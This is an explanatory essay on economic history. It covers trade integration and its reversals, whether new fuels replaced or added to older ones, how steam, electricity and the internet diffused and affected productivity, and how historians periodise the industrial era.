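| About 1870 to 1913 | Rapid convergence in grain, meat, cotton and metals | Prices in pairs of ports |

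### From goods to stages of production to services

What people can buy and sell at a distance has also changed. The economist Richard Baldwin describes three costs that fell at different times. From about 1820, steam made it cheap to move goods, so people no longer had to live near the farms and factories that supplied them. Know-how was still expensive to move, so factories clustered together, mostly in countries that were growing rich.

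From about 1990, cheaper communication allowed companies to coordinate factories in several countries. A firm could design a product in one country, make the parts in a second and assemble them in a third, taking its know-how to workers abroad instead of hiring near its headquarters. As a third cost, that of bringing people face to face, falls, partly thanks to the internet, more services can be traded between countries, and an accountant or designer can work for clients on another continent without moving.

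Shipping costs support Baldwin's distinction between the first two stages. O'Rourke and Williamson cite research showing that ocean freight rates rose in the late 20th century while air freight became much cheaper. Cheaper sea transport therefore can't explain why production spread across borders. The stages overlapped, however, since merchants, bankers and insurers sold services abroad long before the internet, and trade in goods kept growing through all three stages.

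Each stage also exposes different groups to foreign competition. Cheap American grain in the late 19th century hurt British landowners but helped British workers by making food cheaper. The spread of factories to China hurt some industrial workers in rich countries. O'Rourke cites a study in which American regions with more exposure to Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007 had higher unemployment and lower wages. He adds that such local damage has lasted much longer than economists used to expect.

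### How integration goes backwards

Price gaps have narrowed and then widened again several times. Coffee prices in Amsterdam and Asia converged between the 1730s and 1780s, but the wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France wiped out the gain. The mark-up on pepper reached a 250-year high in the 1790s and had fallen back to its early-17th-century level by the 1820s. Some of the sharp convergence in prices after 1815 was therefore a recovery from war.

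The largest modern reversal came between the world wars. In the 1930s governments raised tariffs, set quotas on imports and restricted access to foreign currency. O'Rourke cites two studies that found widening international price gaps for farm products and food, although a third found little or no widening between Europe and Asia. The ratio of world exports to world output, which the economic historians Giovanni Federico and Antonio Tena-Junguito have estimated back to 1800, rose for most of the 19th century, fell steeply between the wars and did not recover until well after 1945.

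Trade barriers fell for a different reason during the recovery than they had earlier. Before 1914, falling transport costs had cut the barriers to Atlantic trade by about 45 percentage points. After 1945, politicians removed barriers that their predecessors had put up, and rich countries' tariffs on manufactured goods fell from 40 per cent in the late 1940s to 7 per cent in the late 1970s.

Neither a single accelerating curve nor a one-way step change allows for a reversal of this kind. The accelerating curve can fairly be defended as a description of world output, which grew faster than ever after 1945, and Roodman's version of it includes random setbacks. But the retreat from trade was not entirely random. O'Rourke's colleague Jeffrey Williamson suggested in 1996 that the globalisation of the late 19th century may have "seeded its own destruction", because it created losers who could demand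 protection. European governments had begun raising tariffs in the late 1870s, partly to shield farmers from cheap grain.

World trade had been growing faster than world output, but after 2011 it grew only about as fast, and in 2016 it grew more slowly. O'Rourke did not regard this as another reversal. Average tariffs barely rose between 2008 and 2017, trade picked up again in 2017, and he knew of no evidence that international price gaps had widened since 2008. Companies might have been buying fewer parts abroad just because relative wages had changed. However, he was writing in November 2018, when the United States and its trading partners had only begun to raise tariffs on each other. The United States raised its tariffs much further in 2025.

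## What energy statistics show about coal, oil and earlier fuels

World energy use grew in every decade from 1800 to 2000. The largest source changed twice, from wood to coal and then from coal to oil. People disagree about whether newer fuels replaced older ones or added to them, mostly because a fuel's share of the total can fall while people burn more of it than ever.

### Shares and quantities

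Suppose a country uses 100 units of energy a year and gets half of them from coal. If total energy use quadruples to 400 units while coal use doubles from 50 to 100, coal's share falls to a quarter. A chart of shares would show coal in steep decline, although the country uses twice as much of it as before.

World coal use nearly doubled between 1910 and 1970, from 731 million to 1,387 million tonnes of oil equivalent, according to Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*. (A tonne of oil equivalent is the heat from burning a tonne of oil, about 42 billion joules.) Total energy use grew 3.7-fold over the same years, so coal's share fell from 52 to 27 per cent. The energy economist Richard Newell (2018) described the changing shares worldwide as a "transition" story and the absolute growth as an "addition" story. Our World in Data's *Energy Mix* points out that only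 the quantity burned matters for the climate.

The sociologists Richard York and Shannon Elizabeth Bell made the same distinction in *Energy transitions or additions?* (2019). In an energy transition, a new source replaces an old fuel, so people use less of the old one, whereas in an energy addition the new source adds to the old one. They classed the shifts from wood to coal and from coal to oil as additions because use of the older fuel kept growing. They worried that calling the growth of wind and solar power a transition would weaken support for policies that cut fossil fuel use directly.

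### Wood, coal, oil and gas since 1800

The table gives world energy use in millions of tonnes of oil equivalent. The figures up to 2000 come from Encyclopédie de l'énergie. "Biomass" is mostly firewood, and "other" is mostly hydroelectric, nuclear, wind and solar power.

| Year | Biomass | Coal | Oil | Gas | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 298 | 7 | – | – | – | 305 |
| 1850 | 438 | 45 | – | – | – | 483 |
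| 1900 | 581 | 480 | 25 | 5 | – | 1,092 |
| 1950 | 545 | 925 | 505 | 153 | 29 | 2,158 |
| 1970 | 643 | 1,387 | 2,237 | 815 | 107 | 5,189 |
| 2000 | 1,096 | 2,116 | 3,542 | 2,026 | 465 | 9,242 |
| 2025 | not counted | 3,970 | 4,800 | 3,600 | 1,980 | 14,350 |

The figures in the last row are converted from 2025 data from the Energy Institute, whose annual review is the standard source for recent years. The review excludes firewood that households gather, and its definitions differ slightly from those behind the earlier rows.

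Biomass supplied more than 90 per cent of the world's energy until 1843 and less than half from 1903. The amount burned still more than tripled between 1800 and 2000, despite falling by about 9 per cent between 1910 and 1950. World population grew about sixfold over the two centuries, so biomass burned per person fell by roughly 40 per cent.

Asia and Africa account for more than four-fifths of the increase in biomass use after 1950. The figures for Africa are among the least reliable in the series because nobody recorded most of the firewood burned there. The compilers instead multiplied the population by an assumed consumption per person, so much of the apparent growth in African firewood use comes from population growth and that assumption.

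The growth rate of total energy use peaked in the third quarter of the 20th century, as did that of world population, rather than rising continuously. Energy use grew by about 0.9 per cent a year in the first half of the 19th century, 1.6 per cent in the second half and 1.4 per cent from 1900 to 1950. Growth then jumped to 4.5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1970. Some scientists wanted to mark this surge as the start of a new geological epoch, the Anthropocene. Growth fell to 1.9 per cent a year from 1970 to 2000. DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) gives 1.7 per cent for 2025.

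By York and Bell's definition, the world was still adding energy sources in 2025. Coal, oil, gas, wind, solar, hydro and nuclear power had all reached record highs, according to Nick Wayth, chief executive of the Energy Institute (Dalrymple, 2026). Renewables grew the most, by 3.3 exajoules (billions of billions of joules), about a third of the growth in total supply. Oil grew by 2.5 exajoules and gas by 2.4.

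These totals understate the contribution of wind and solar. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026) puts the fossil fuel share at 86.2 per cent in 2025, compared with 91 per cent in 1986, but argues that this measure inflates it. The statistics count all the heat from the coal burned in a power station, including the majority lost up the chimney or into cooling water, but only the electricity from a wind farm. If a country burns 200 units of coal to make 80 units of electricity, and wind then takes over half of the supply, the statistics record 100 units of coal and 40 of wind. Wind therefore appears to provide 29 per cent of the energy when it provides half of the electricity.

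### Fressoz and the timber in the coal mines

The historian of science Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *More and More and More* (English edition 2024) that the additions York and Bell describe depend on one another, because people need each fuel and material to produce the others. He calls this relationship a symbiosis.

Fressoz's best example is the timber in coal mines. Miners held up the tunnels with wooden props, which bent under the rock and had to be replaced regularly. In *The myth of energy transition* (2025), an interview with CNRS News, he says that British mines used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic metres of props a year in the early 20th century. A century earlier, the British had burned about 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood. The Pensive Quill (2025) quotes his conclusion that "Without abundant wood, Europe would simply have had no coal".

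Fressoz adds that trees for props take longer to grow and need about four times as much land as firewood. He estimates that Britain used six to seven times as much forest to produce its energy in 1900 as in 1750. The volumes he gives in the interview imply only three to five times as much, but even the lower figure is a large increase for wood, which people usually describe as a fuel that was replaced.

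Britain mined about 225 million tons of coal in 1900, or at least 50 tons for each cubic metre of pit props. A cubic metre of dry wood weighs about half a ton, and a bone-dry ton of wood contains about as much heat as a ton of coal, according to the historian Paul Warde's *The rise of coal* (2025). So although coal depended on wood, as Fressoz claims, using wood as props gave access to about a hundred times as much heat as burning it.

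Oil depends on coal in a similar way, because cars need steel. In 2020, about three-quarters of the world's steel came from furnaces that burned at least a billion tonnes of coal. Forestry in turn depends on oil. A review of the book in The Nation (2025) reports that loggers now use two to three litres of diesel for each cubic metre of wood.

New technology can also increase the use of an old fuel. Electric light made kerosene lamps obsolete, but by the 2000s car headlights alone used much more oil than the world used in 1900, when most oil went into lamps.

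The mine timber also involved a good deal of labour that energy statistics don't record. Bickhardt (2025), in *The Accumulation of Energies*, describes how mine owners paid by the ton of coal, so miners earned nothing for the time they spent putting up props. At the end of the 19th century, falling roofs killed about one European miner in a thousand every year. In 1913, striking miners in Colorado demanded pay for this unpaid "dead work". Bickhardt criticises Fressoz for dropping these conflicts when he turns to climate policy and concentrating on technical limits instead.

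Fressoz also asks why people came to believe that each fuel replaced the one before. He traces the phrase "energy transition" to American nuclear scientists of the 1950s to 1970s, who expected reactors to take over from fossil fuels in three or four centuries. In the 1970s the Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti plotted each fuel's share of the world's energy instead of stacking the quantities, which made the fuels appear to rise and fade in turn. President Jimmy Carter described such a sequence on American television in 1977.

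Fressoz acknowledges exceptions, such as whale oil, which disappeared as a fuel, and the steam engines that diesel replaced between the world wars. His account of wood and coal ends with a "gradual disengagement" starting in the middle of the 20th century, a phrase that could also describe the late stages of a transition.

### How long past shifts took

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil is the best-known source for the view that energy shifts are slow. Coal supplied 5 per cent of the world's energy in 1840 and 50 per cent in about 1900, according to figures IHS Markit takes from his work. Penn State's *Energy Transitions*, which also draws on Smil, says oil took 50 years from its first commercial production in the 1860s to reach 10 per cent of the market and another 30 years to reach 25 per cent. Natural gas did not reach 20 per cent until 1970.

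Smil wrote in Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* that renewables were not growing faster than earlier fuels had, and that their growth would not speed up, partly because energy demand was rising quickly. The second claim now looks weaker, since world solar output grew by 30 per cent in 2025, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). His forecast of a slow transition overall still looks reasonable, since renewables other than hydropower made up about 6 per cent of measured supply that year.

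Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016) points out that Smil's charts combine all countries into a world total. That total changes slowly when countries switch fuels at different dates, even if each switches fairly quickly. Smil agrees that some countries can move faster. The regional figures from Encyclopédie de l'énergie, which include separate estimates for England, show how far apart the dates were.

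| Place | When coal overtook biomass |
|---|---|
| England | Between the 1620s and the 1670s |
| North America | Soon after 1890 |
| World | About 1905 |
| Asia | Late 1970s |
| Africa | Had not happened by 2000 |

In North America, coal's share of energy use rose quickly, from 6 per cent in 1850 to 64 per cent in 1900. Latin America largely skipped coal and built its industry on oil. Historians have to estimate how much firewood people burned, so their dates for England's shift to coal vary, and some estimates for the world differ by 15 years or more.

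The table gives some of the clearest evidence for overlapping transitions. The first region switched more than three centuries before the last, and parts of the world were still moving from wood to coal when others were moving from coal to gas. Warde makes a similar point about England, where the national change was the sum of local changes at different speeds. In the 17th century, places with good water transport from a coalfield burned coal while places without it still burned wood.

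### Where an older fuel gave way

Within individual countries, some new fuels did replace older ones. England and Wales burned about 22.6 petajoules of firewood a year in the 1750s but only 2.2 in the 1840s. (A petajoule is a thousandth of an exajoule.) In *The Delusion of “No Energy Transition”*, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed objects to Fressoz more generally that world totals hide real and rapid transitions.

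Britain last generated electricity from coal on 30 September 2024 (Warde 2024, *The organic economy*). Coal had supplied about two-fifths of the country's electricity in 2012. The government then taxed power stations' carbon emissions more heavily, and gas and wind replaced coal within twelve years. Belgium, Austria, Sweden and Portugal had already closed their last coal power stations. France got less than a tenth of its electricity from nuclear power in the mid-1970s and about three-quarters by 1990.

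Fressoz points out that the Drax power station in Yorkshire, once the largest coal plant in Britain, now burns at least four times as much wood as the whole country did two centuries ago. He accepts that one can speak of a transition in electricity, but electricity accounts for only about 40 per cent of emissions. He argues that steel, cement and aviation are much harder to change.

A decline in the use of a fuel is not always permanent. North American coal use fell by a third between 1920 and 1960, then rose to two and a half times its 1960 level by 2000. North American biomass use halved between 1880 and 1970 but was back at its 1880 level by 2000. In 2025, coal-fired generation fell in China and India but rose by 13 per cent in the United States, according to the Energy Institute. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* attributes the American rise to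 high natural gas prices.

An old fuel shrinks only when new sources grow by more than total demand does. For most of the last two centuries, demand grew quickly and few governments tried to stop people from burning coal or oil. The record of new fuels adding to old ones therefore shows what happens when a new source arrives and little holds back the old one. It is good evidence against expecting cheap solar power alone to remove fossil fuels, but much weaker evidence that a tax, a ban or a large enough price gap would fail, because there are few large-scale examples of these.

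In 17th-century England, price alone was enough to make people switch from firewood to coal. Warde rejects the old idea that they switched because they had cut down their woods. The supply of firewood rose slowly until the middle of the 18th century. Coal was cheaper because a miner could produce more heat in an hour than a woodcutter, and because a wagon of coal contained less air and water than a wagon of wood. Between the 1580s and the 1610s, the price of coal in London hardly changed, while the price Westminster's abbey college paid for a bundle of firewood rose by over 80 per cent.

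### Coal and the limit set by land

The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that coal brought a much deeper change than adding one more fuel would, even if people burned more wood after it arrived than before. *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley 2010) starts from what he calls an organic economy, in which nearly all energy comes from plants. Firewood provides heat, while food and fodder power the muscles of people and animals. Wool, leather and timber also come from the land, and because all these products compete for it, growth in one eventually raises the cost of the others.

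Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all concluded that growth must therefore stop. In his summary for VoxEU, Wrigley argues that their reasoning was sound for every economy they knew. It failed because coal is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years. A country that burns coal can use this stock as fast as miners dig it up, instead of relying on each year's plant growth.

Wrigley measured the effect in "ghost acres", the extra woodland that England would have needed to get the same heat from wood. In 1700, when England mined about 2.2 million tons of coal, this was 2 to 3 million acres. By 1800 it was 11 million acres, more than a third of the country. At the same rate of about one acre per ton, the 52 million tons mined in the 1850s would have required about 52 million acres, well over England's total area of 32 million. Warde's estimate for 1800 is about three times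 Wrigley's, equal to the whole of England, because the two assume different wood yields per acre. Both estimates put England close to the limit of its land.

Coal first removed the limit on the supply of heat. Brewers, brickmakers, glassmakers and salt boilers had mostly switched to it by 1700, and Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* attributes coal's early rise to this demand for heat. Machines and transport still relied mainly on muscle, wind and water until the steam engine turned heat into motion, a change Wrigley considers the final step out of the organic economy.

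| England and Wales | 1560s | 1700s | 1750s | 1800s | 1850s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal's share of energy | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |
| Energy per person (billion joules a year) | 20.5 | 29.6 | 35.1 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

This break was gradual. Coal use grew by about 1.6 per cent a year between the 1560s and the 1750s, then by 2.1 per cent a year until the 1800s and 2.8 per cent until the 1850s. Total energy use accelerated partly because coal's share grew, as in Hanson's growth modes, and partly because coal use itself grew faster after 1750. Bouscasse and colleagues find that land mattered much less to British output by 1860, which fits Wrigley's account.

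Clark and Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, found that coal output grew mainly because demand rose, rather than because mining improved, and that owning coal reserves added very little to British incomes. They measured the contribution to incomes partly through the rents that landowners charged for coal in the ground. These rents were low, which suggests that coal was plentiful, but they are a poor guide to how much the economy would have lost without any coal. Wrigley also accepts that mining itself changed little. A miner dug about 200 tons a year in the 17th century and perhaps 300 in 1851.

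The historian Kenneth Pomeranz suggested that overseas land may have done more than coal to relieve Britain's land shortage in the first decades of the 19th century. *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization* tested this by adding up the land needed to produce the goods Britain traded. Except in the early 19th century, Britain exported more of this "embodied" land than it imported, and coal generally did more than trade to relieve the shortage.

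The world burns more wood now than it did in 1800, but wood could not support the present economy. Warde calculates that European land would have to be about 30 times as productive as it was before coal to supply the energy Europe uses today. Wind turbines and solar panels avoid this limit differently from coal, because they capture energy without growing plants.

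## How steam, electricity and the internet spread

Coal could drive machinery only where there was a steam engine, and steam engines spread slowly. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 water wheels still supplied as much power in Britain as steam engines did. National totals for energy or output don't show such delays. Economists therefore also track individual technologies, studying when a country first used each one, how fast it spread and how much of it people eventually used.

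### Lag, speed and depth

The simplest record is a diffusion curve, the share of possible users who have adopted a technology. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give the standard S-shaped form, which amounts to

share = c / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is the year, c is the ceiling, b is the speed, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. The share reaches half its ceiling when t = −a/b and takes about 4.4/b years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of it. The economist Zvi Griliches used such curves in 1957 to describe how American farmers adopted hybrid corn.

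An adoption share counts every user equally, so a household with one light bulb counts as much as one with forty appliances. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies stop following the S-shaped formula once the measure includes how much each person uses them. Electricity use per person, for example, can keep rising long after every home has a connection.

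Later work replaced the share with a lag and a depth. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer ones faster. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries. Leaving out national income and other controls, their equation is roughly

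log of use = depth + trend × t + k × log(t − invention year − lag)

Use of a technology climbs steeply when it first arrives, and the curve then flattens towards a straight line. A longer lag moves a country's curve to the right, and a lower depth moves it down. If one country's curve is still flattening when another's is nearly straight, the technology probably reached the first country later. Comin and Mestieri can therefore estimate a lag without a record of first use, but only about 65 per cent of their estimates were precise and plausible enough to keep.

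| Technology | Invention year | Average lag (years) | Depth of use in the average country, Western level = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Over two centuries, the gap between Western and other countries narrowed in how soon they adopted new technologies but widened in how much they used them. On Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 years to reach the rest. For one invented in 1980, the lags are about 11 and 14.5 years. Over the same period, depth of use outside the West fell from about 55 to 25 per cent of the Western level. In their model, these differences in lag and depth account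 for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups since 1820.

Comin and Mestieri measure the gap in depth of use but don't explain it. They mention possible causes, including a lack of credit, a lack of things a technology needs (such as roads for cars), and interest groups that use politics to limit a new technology. Comin and colleagues also found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 per cent a year. Both findings can be true, because late adopters can close part of the gap in each technology and still start further behind in the next one.

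Fink and colleagues added mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric cars, and concluded that depth of use is converging for technologies invented after 1990. Depth of use for 4G mobile networks in poorer countries was 135 per cent of the rich-country level. But the only technologies invented after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, and the data for these count everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

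The short lags of recent technologies also call for some caution. In data that end in 2023, a technology launched in 2009 can't show a lag of more than 14 years. Lags also depend on the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch and get a lag of 2 years, but they date solar power from a laboratory cell of 1954 and get 56. The fall in lags over two centuries is too large for these problems to explain fully, but they make recent acceleration look stronger than it is.

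### Steam

Steam, electricity and the internet are all *general-purpose technologies*, which CORE Econ's *The continuous technological revolution* defines as technologies that many sectors can use and that lead to further inventions. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) warns that economists have given so many things this label, from the waterwheel to lasers, that the idea may be getting out of hand. The idea still implies that a general-purpose technology should add little to growth at first, a lot after several decades, and less again as its uses run out.

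Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measured steam's contribution to growth in Britain with *growth accounting*, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam contributes in two ways. First, each worker has more steam power. The growth in steam power per worker is multiplied by the share of national income that comes from engines. Between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year and income from engines was 1.2 per cent of national income, so the extra power added about 0.06 per cent a year. Second, engines become cheaper to run. At constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplied by the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910, the saving came to 1.84 per cent of GDP, or about 0.05 per cent a year over forty years.

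| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The figures are percentage points of annual growth in output per worker. Steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830, when engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital. A horsepower in a Lancashire mill cost the same in 1830 as in 1800. High-pressure engines used much less coal, so Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, adopted them early in the century. Textile mills had to wait until the 1840s for a better boiler. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

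The published version of *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004) dates the peak of steam's contribution to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Two-thirds of that peak came from railways, which did not exist in Watt's time, and the contribution of stationary engines was still rising after 1870. Steam therefore had at least two diffusion curves, and the date of the peak depends on adding them together.

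Growth accounting does not count the gains that steam brought to other industries, such as those from the larger factories and cities that better engines made possible. Crafts thinks these gains came mostly after 1850, which would strengthen his conclusion about timing. Growth accounting also doesn't show how the economy would have grown without steam, so it can't refute Wrigley's argument that coal freed Britain from the limits of its land. But it is good evidence that steam did not cause the acceleration in British output before 1830.

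### Electricity

American factories switched from steam to electricity much faster than British industry had switched from water to steam, but for two decades their productivity hardly improved. The economic historian Paul David, who made this delay famous, pointed out that electricity drove only about 5 per cent of factory machinery at the turn of the century and took roughly another two decades to reach 50 per cent (David 1990). He was writing when economists were puzzled that computers were widespread but did not seem to be raising measured productivity. He noted that people in 1900 were as far in time from Edison's light bulb as his readers were from the first microprocessors.

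*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the machinery changed. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Workers also had to keep thousands of oilers filled and tighten the belts as they stretched.

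At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. In 1895 a single motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. Later, owners divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called *unit drive*.

Unit drive removed the reason for the old factory layout. Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. These gains required a new building, and few owners would demolish a factory that still made money. According to David and Wright, electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper after about 1914, and owners then built new plants during the investment boom of the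 1920s.

| Year | Share of factory drive that was electric | Growth of manufacturing productivity |
|---|---|---|
| About 1900 | 5% | Under 1% a year for some three decades before 1919 |
| About 1920 | 50% | Over 5% a year from 1919 to 1929 |
| 1929 | 78% | |

The adoption of electric drive closely fits an ordinary S-curve, with the ratio of electric to other drive doubling about every five years both before and after 1920. Total factor productivity rose less smoothly. The first half of the switch to electricity produced almost no gain, and the next quarter came with a surge. No one could have predicted this from the adoption curve alone.

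David and Wright attribute the surge to electricity and changes in the labour market together. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work. Henry Ford was also openly teaching other firms his assembly-line methods.

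One piece of evidence that electricity mattered is that productivity sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. This suggests a common cause, but higher wages also affected every industry. Better evidence is that industries that electrified more also raised their output per unit of capital more. This fits the account that electricity allowed lighter buildings and kept machines running more of the time, and it is harder to explain by wages alone.

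### The internet

Internet use has spread much faster than steam or electricity did. CORE Econ gives 2.6 million users worldwide in 1990 and 4.7 billion in 2020. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, puts the number at about 400 million in 2000 and 2 billion in 2010. The number of users therefore doubled about every 1.4 years in the 1990s, every 4 years in the 2000s and every 8 years in the 2010s, with doubling times lengthening as they do on an S-curve.

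The effect on American productivity came early and then faded. Crafts reports estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that output per hour grew by 1.54 per cent a year in 1991–95 and 2.43 per cent in 1996–2001. The contribution of computers, software and telecoms equipment rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to explain the whole acceleration. The later figure was more than four times steam's best contribution in Britain, though about 0.2 points of the difference come from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. The estimates cover all information technology, so the internet's effect can't be separated from that of cheaper chips.

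Growth in output per hour slowed from 2.8 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3 per cent a year between 2005 and 2016, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2017) by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the gains from computers and the internet were real but small. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimates that total factor productivity grew by 1.03 per cent a year in 1994–2004, compared with 1.89 per cent in 1920–70, and by only 0.40 per cent afterwards. On his account, offices and shops had mostly finished replacing paper with computers by about 2004. Electricity, cars and running water had changed far more of daily life, and those changes could happen only once.

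Syverson tested and mostly rejected the idea that the productivity slowdown appears in official figures because they miss the value of free services such as search and online maps. The output lost to the slowdown was far larger than plausible estimates of what free services are worth, and productivity also slowed in countries that used the internet less. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson instead favor delay as the main explanation, because firms need years to retrain workers and redesign their business around a new technology. They cite the dynamo as a precedent.

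They later argued that this delay distorts the productivity figures. When a firm spends money on reorganising, accountants record a cost but no new asset, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high once the reorganisation pays off. Their corrected estimate of total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level in 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it in 2017, which adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth after 2004. This is small compared with a slowdown of 1.5 points, and the correction also raises growth in earlier years.

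Gordon's reading fits the numbers after 2004 better. The dynamo comparison could still prove right about later decades, but it is hard to test because the delays vary so much. Electricity's main gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, and steam's took 80 to 100 years. If computers had followed electricity's timetable, their main gains would have come around 2011, in the middle of the slowdown. But those gains may already have come in the burst of 1995–2004.

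### Old techniques after the new ones arrive

These curves overlap by decades, and people often use more of an old technology after its replacement appears. British water power grew from 70,000 horsepower in 1760 to 230,000 in 1870, a century after Watt's patent, and had fallen only to 178,000 by 1907. Wind power doubled between 1760 and 1830 before it declined. British steam power grew almost fivefold between 1870 and 1907, although the first public power stations opened in the early 1880s. Some older American factories still used electric motors to turn line shafts in the 1960s. The number of first-class letters Americans sent generally rose until 2001, a decade after the World Wide Web opened to the public.

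Use of an old technique can grow with the economy even after a new one is introduced, as coal use did after oil arrived. The old technique can also keep improving, or remain cheaper in some places. Steam did not become cheaper than water power in most places in the United States until the 1850s. This history fits overlapping transitions much better than a break in which new techniques quickly replace old ones everywhere.

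The overlap also makes it harder to find pauses between technologies. Some economists have blamed a British slowdown in the late 19th century on a gap between steam, which was running out of uses, and electricity, which had barely started. Crafts rejects this explanation. Extra steam power added 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in industrial output per worker between 1830 and 1870, and 0.20 points between 1870 and 1910.

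### Why diffusion curves can't rule out faster invention

The share of households that own a telephone cannot exceed 100 per cent, so its curve must flatten however fast technology as a whole is changing. If important inventions arrived 40 years apart, then 20, then 10, then 5, and so on, halving each time, each would still have its own S-curve with a start, a middle and an end, but the gaps between them would shrink towards zero at a finite date. Historians who studied the curves one at a time would see ordinary transitions and miss the acceleration.

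Shorter adoption lags are weak evidence that technological change is accelerating towards a singularity. In Comin and Mestieri's trends, the lag in Western countries halves for every 91 years later that a technology was invented, and elsewhere it halves for every 65 years. A lag that halves at regular intervals never reaches zero, so these trends do not imply a singularity. They also measure how quickly inventions reach different countries, not how often people make them.

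Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) argues that invention itself has sped up. About 2.4 million years passed between the first stone tools and the control of fire, but only 66 years between the first powered flight and the moon landing. Sandberg's objection to lists of turning points applies here too, but better records of recent inventions could hardly explain all of such a large difference.

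Max Roser adds that AI could squeeze decades of change into a year or less, because intelligence is the main driver of innovation. Even if invention sped up that much, new machines would still go into buildings, firms and power grids designed for older ones. Good electric motors were available for about thirty years before most factory owners rebuilt their factories to suit them.

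## How historians divide up the last 250 years

A diffusion curve shows when one technology spread. Anyone describing the whole period since about 1750 also has to decide which changes belong together and where one period ends, and adoption records can't settle that. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) compares nine schemes and finds that they differ even on the number of revolutions. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT count two, the economist Robert Gordon counts three, World Economic Forum founder Klaus Schwab counts four, and Carlota Perez herself counts five.

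| Scheme | Periods | What marks a new period |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee | Late 18th century to about 2000; since then | Machines replace a new kind of human effort, first physical and then mental |
| Gordon | 1750–1830; 1870–1972; since 1972 | A cluster of inventions that changes how people live |
| Schwab | 1784–1870; 1870–1969; since 1969; a fourth now starting | New methods of production |
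| Perez | 1771–1828; 1829–1874; 1875–1907; 1908–1970; since 1971 | New industries with their own cheap input, infrastructure and way of organising work |

Perez and Murray Leach had hoped to pool the data behind the schemes, but they gave up because they found so little data and so much disagreement, even about single industries. They concluded that nobody can call a scheme correct or incorrect, because each is a theory that answers its author's own question. This is only partly true, because a scheme also implies that certain things changed together at certain dates, and the records can contradict that.

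### A singularity that ended in 1918

The simplest scheme has a single break. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi proposes that the singularity was the long nineteenth century and was over by the end of 1918, an idea he calls a "semi-crank pet notion". He takes six things that people expect of a coming singularity and finds each in the past.

The first item on Shalizi's list is exponential growth in technology that makes long-term forecasts impossible, even for geniuses. For example, Smith, Malthus and Ricardo all expected growth to stop while coal was removing the limit they had in mind. The second is a disorienting change in human life, from ecology to ways of thinking. The third is the end of old limits of space and time, and steamships, railways and the telegraph had gone a long way towards that by 1914. The fourth is a fusion of people and machines. Shalizi gives no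 example, but factory hands who worked at the speed of a steam-driven shaft would fit.

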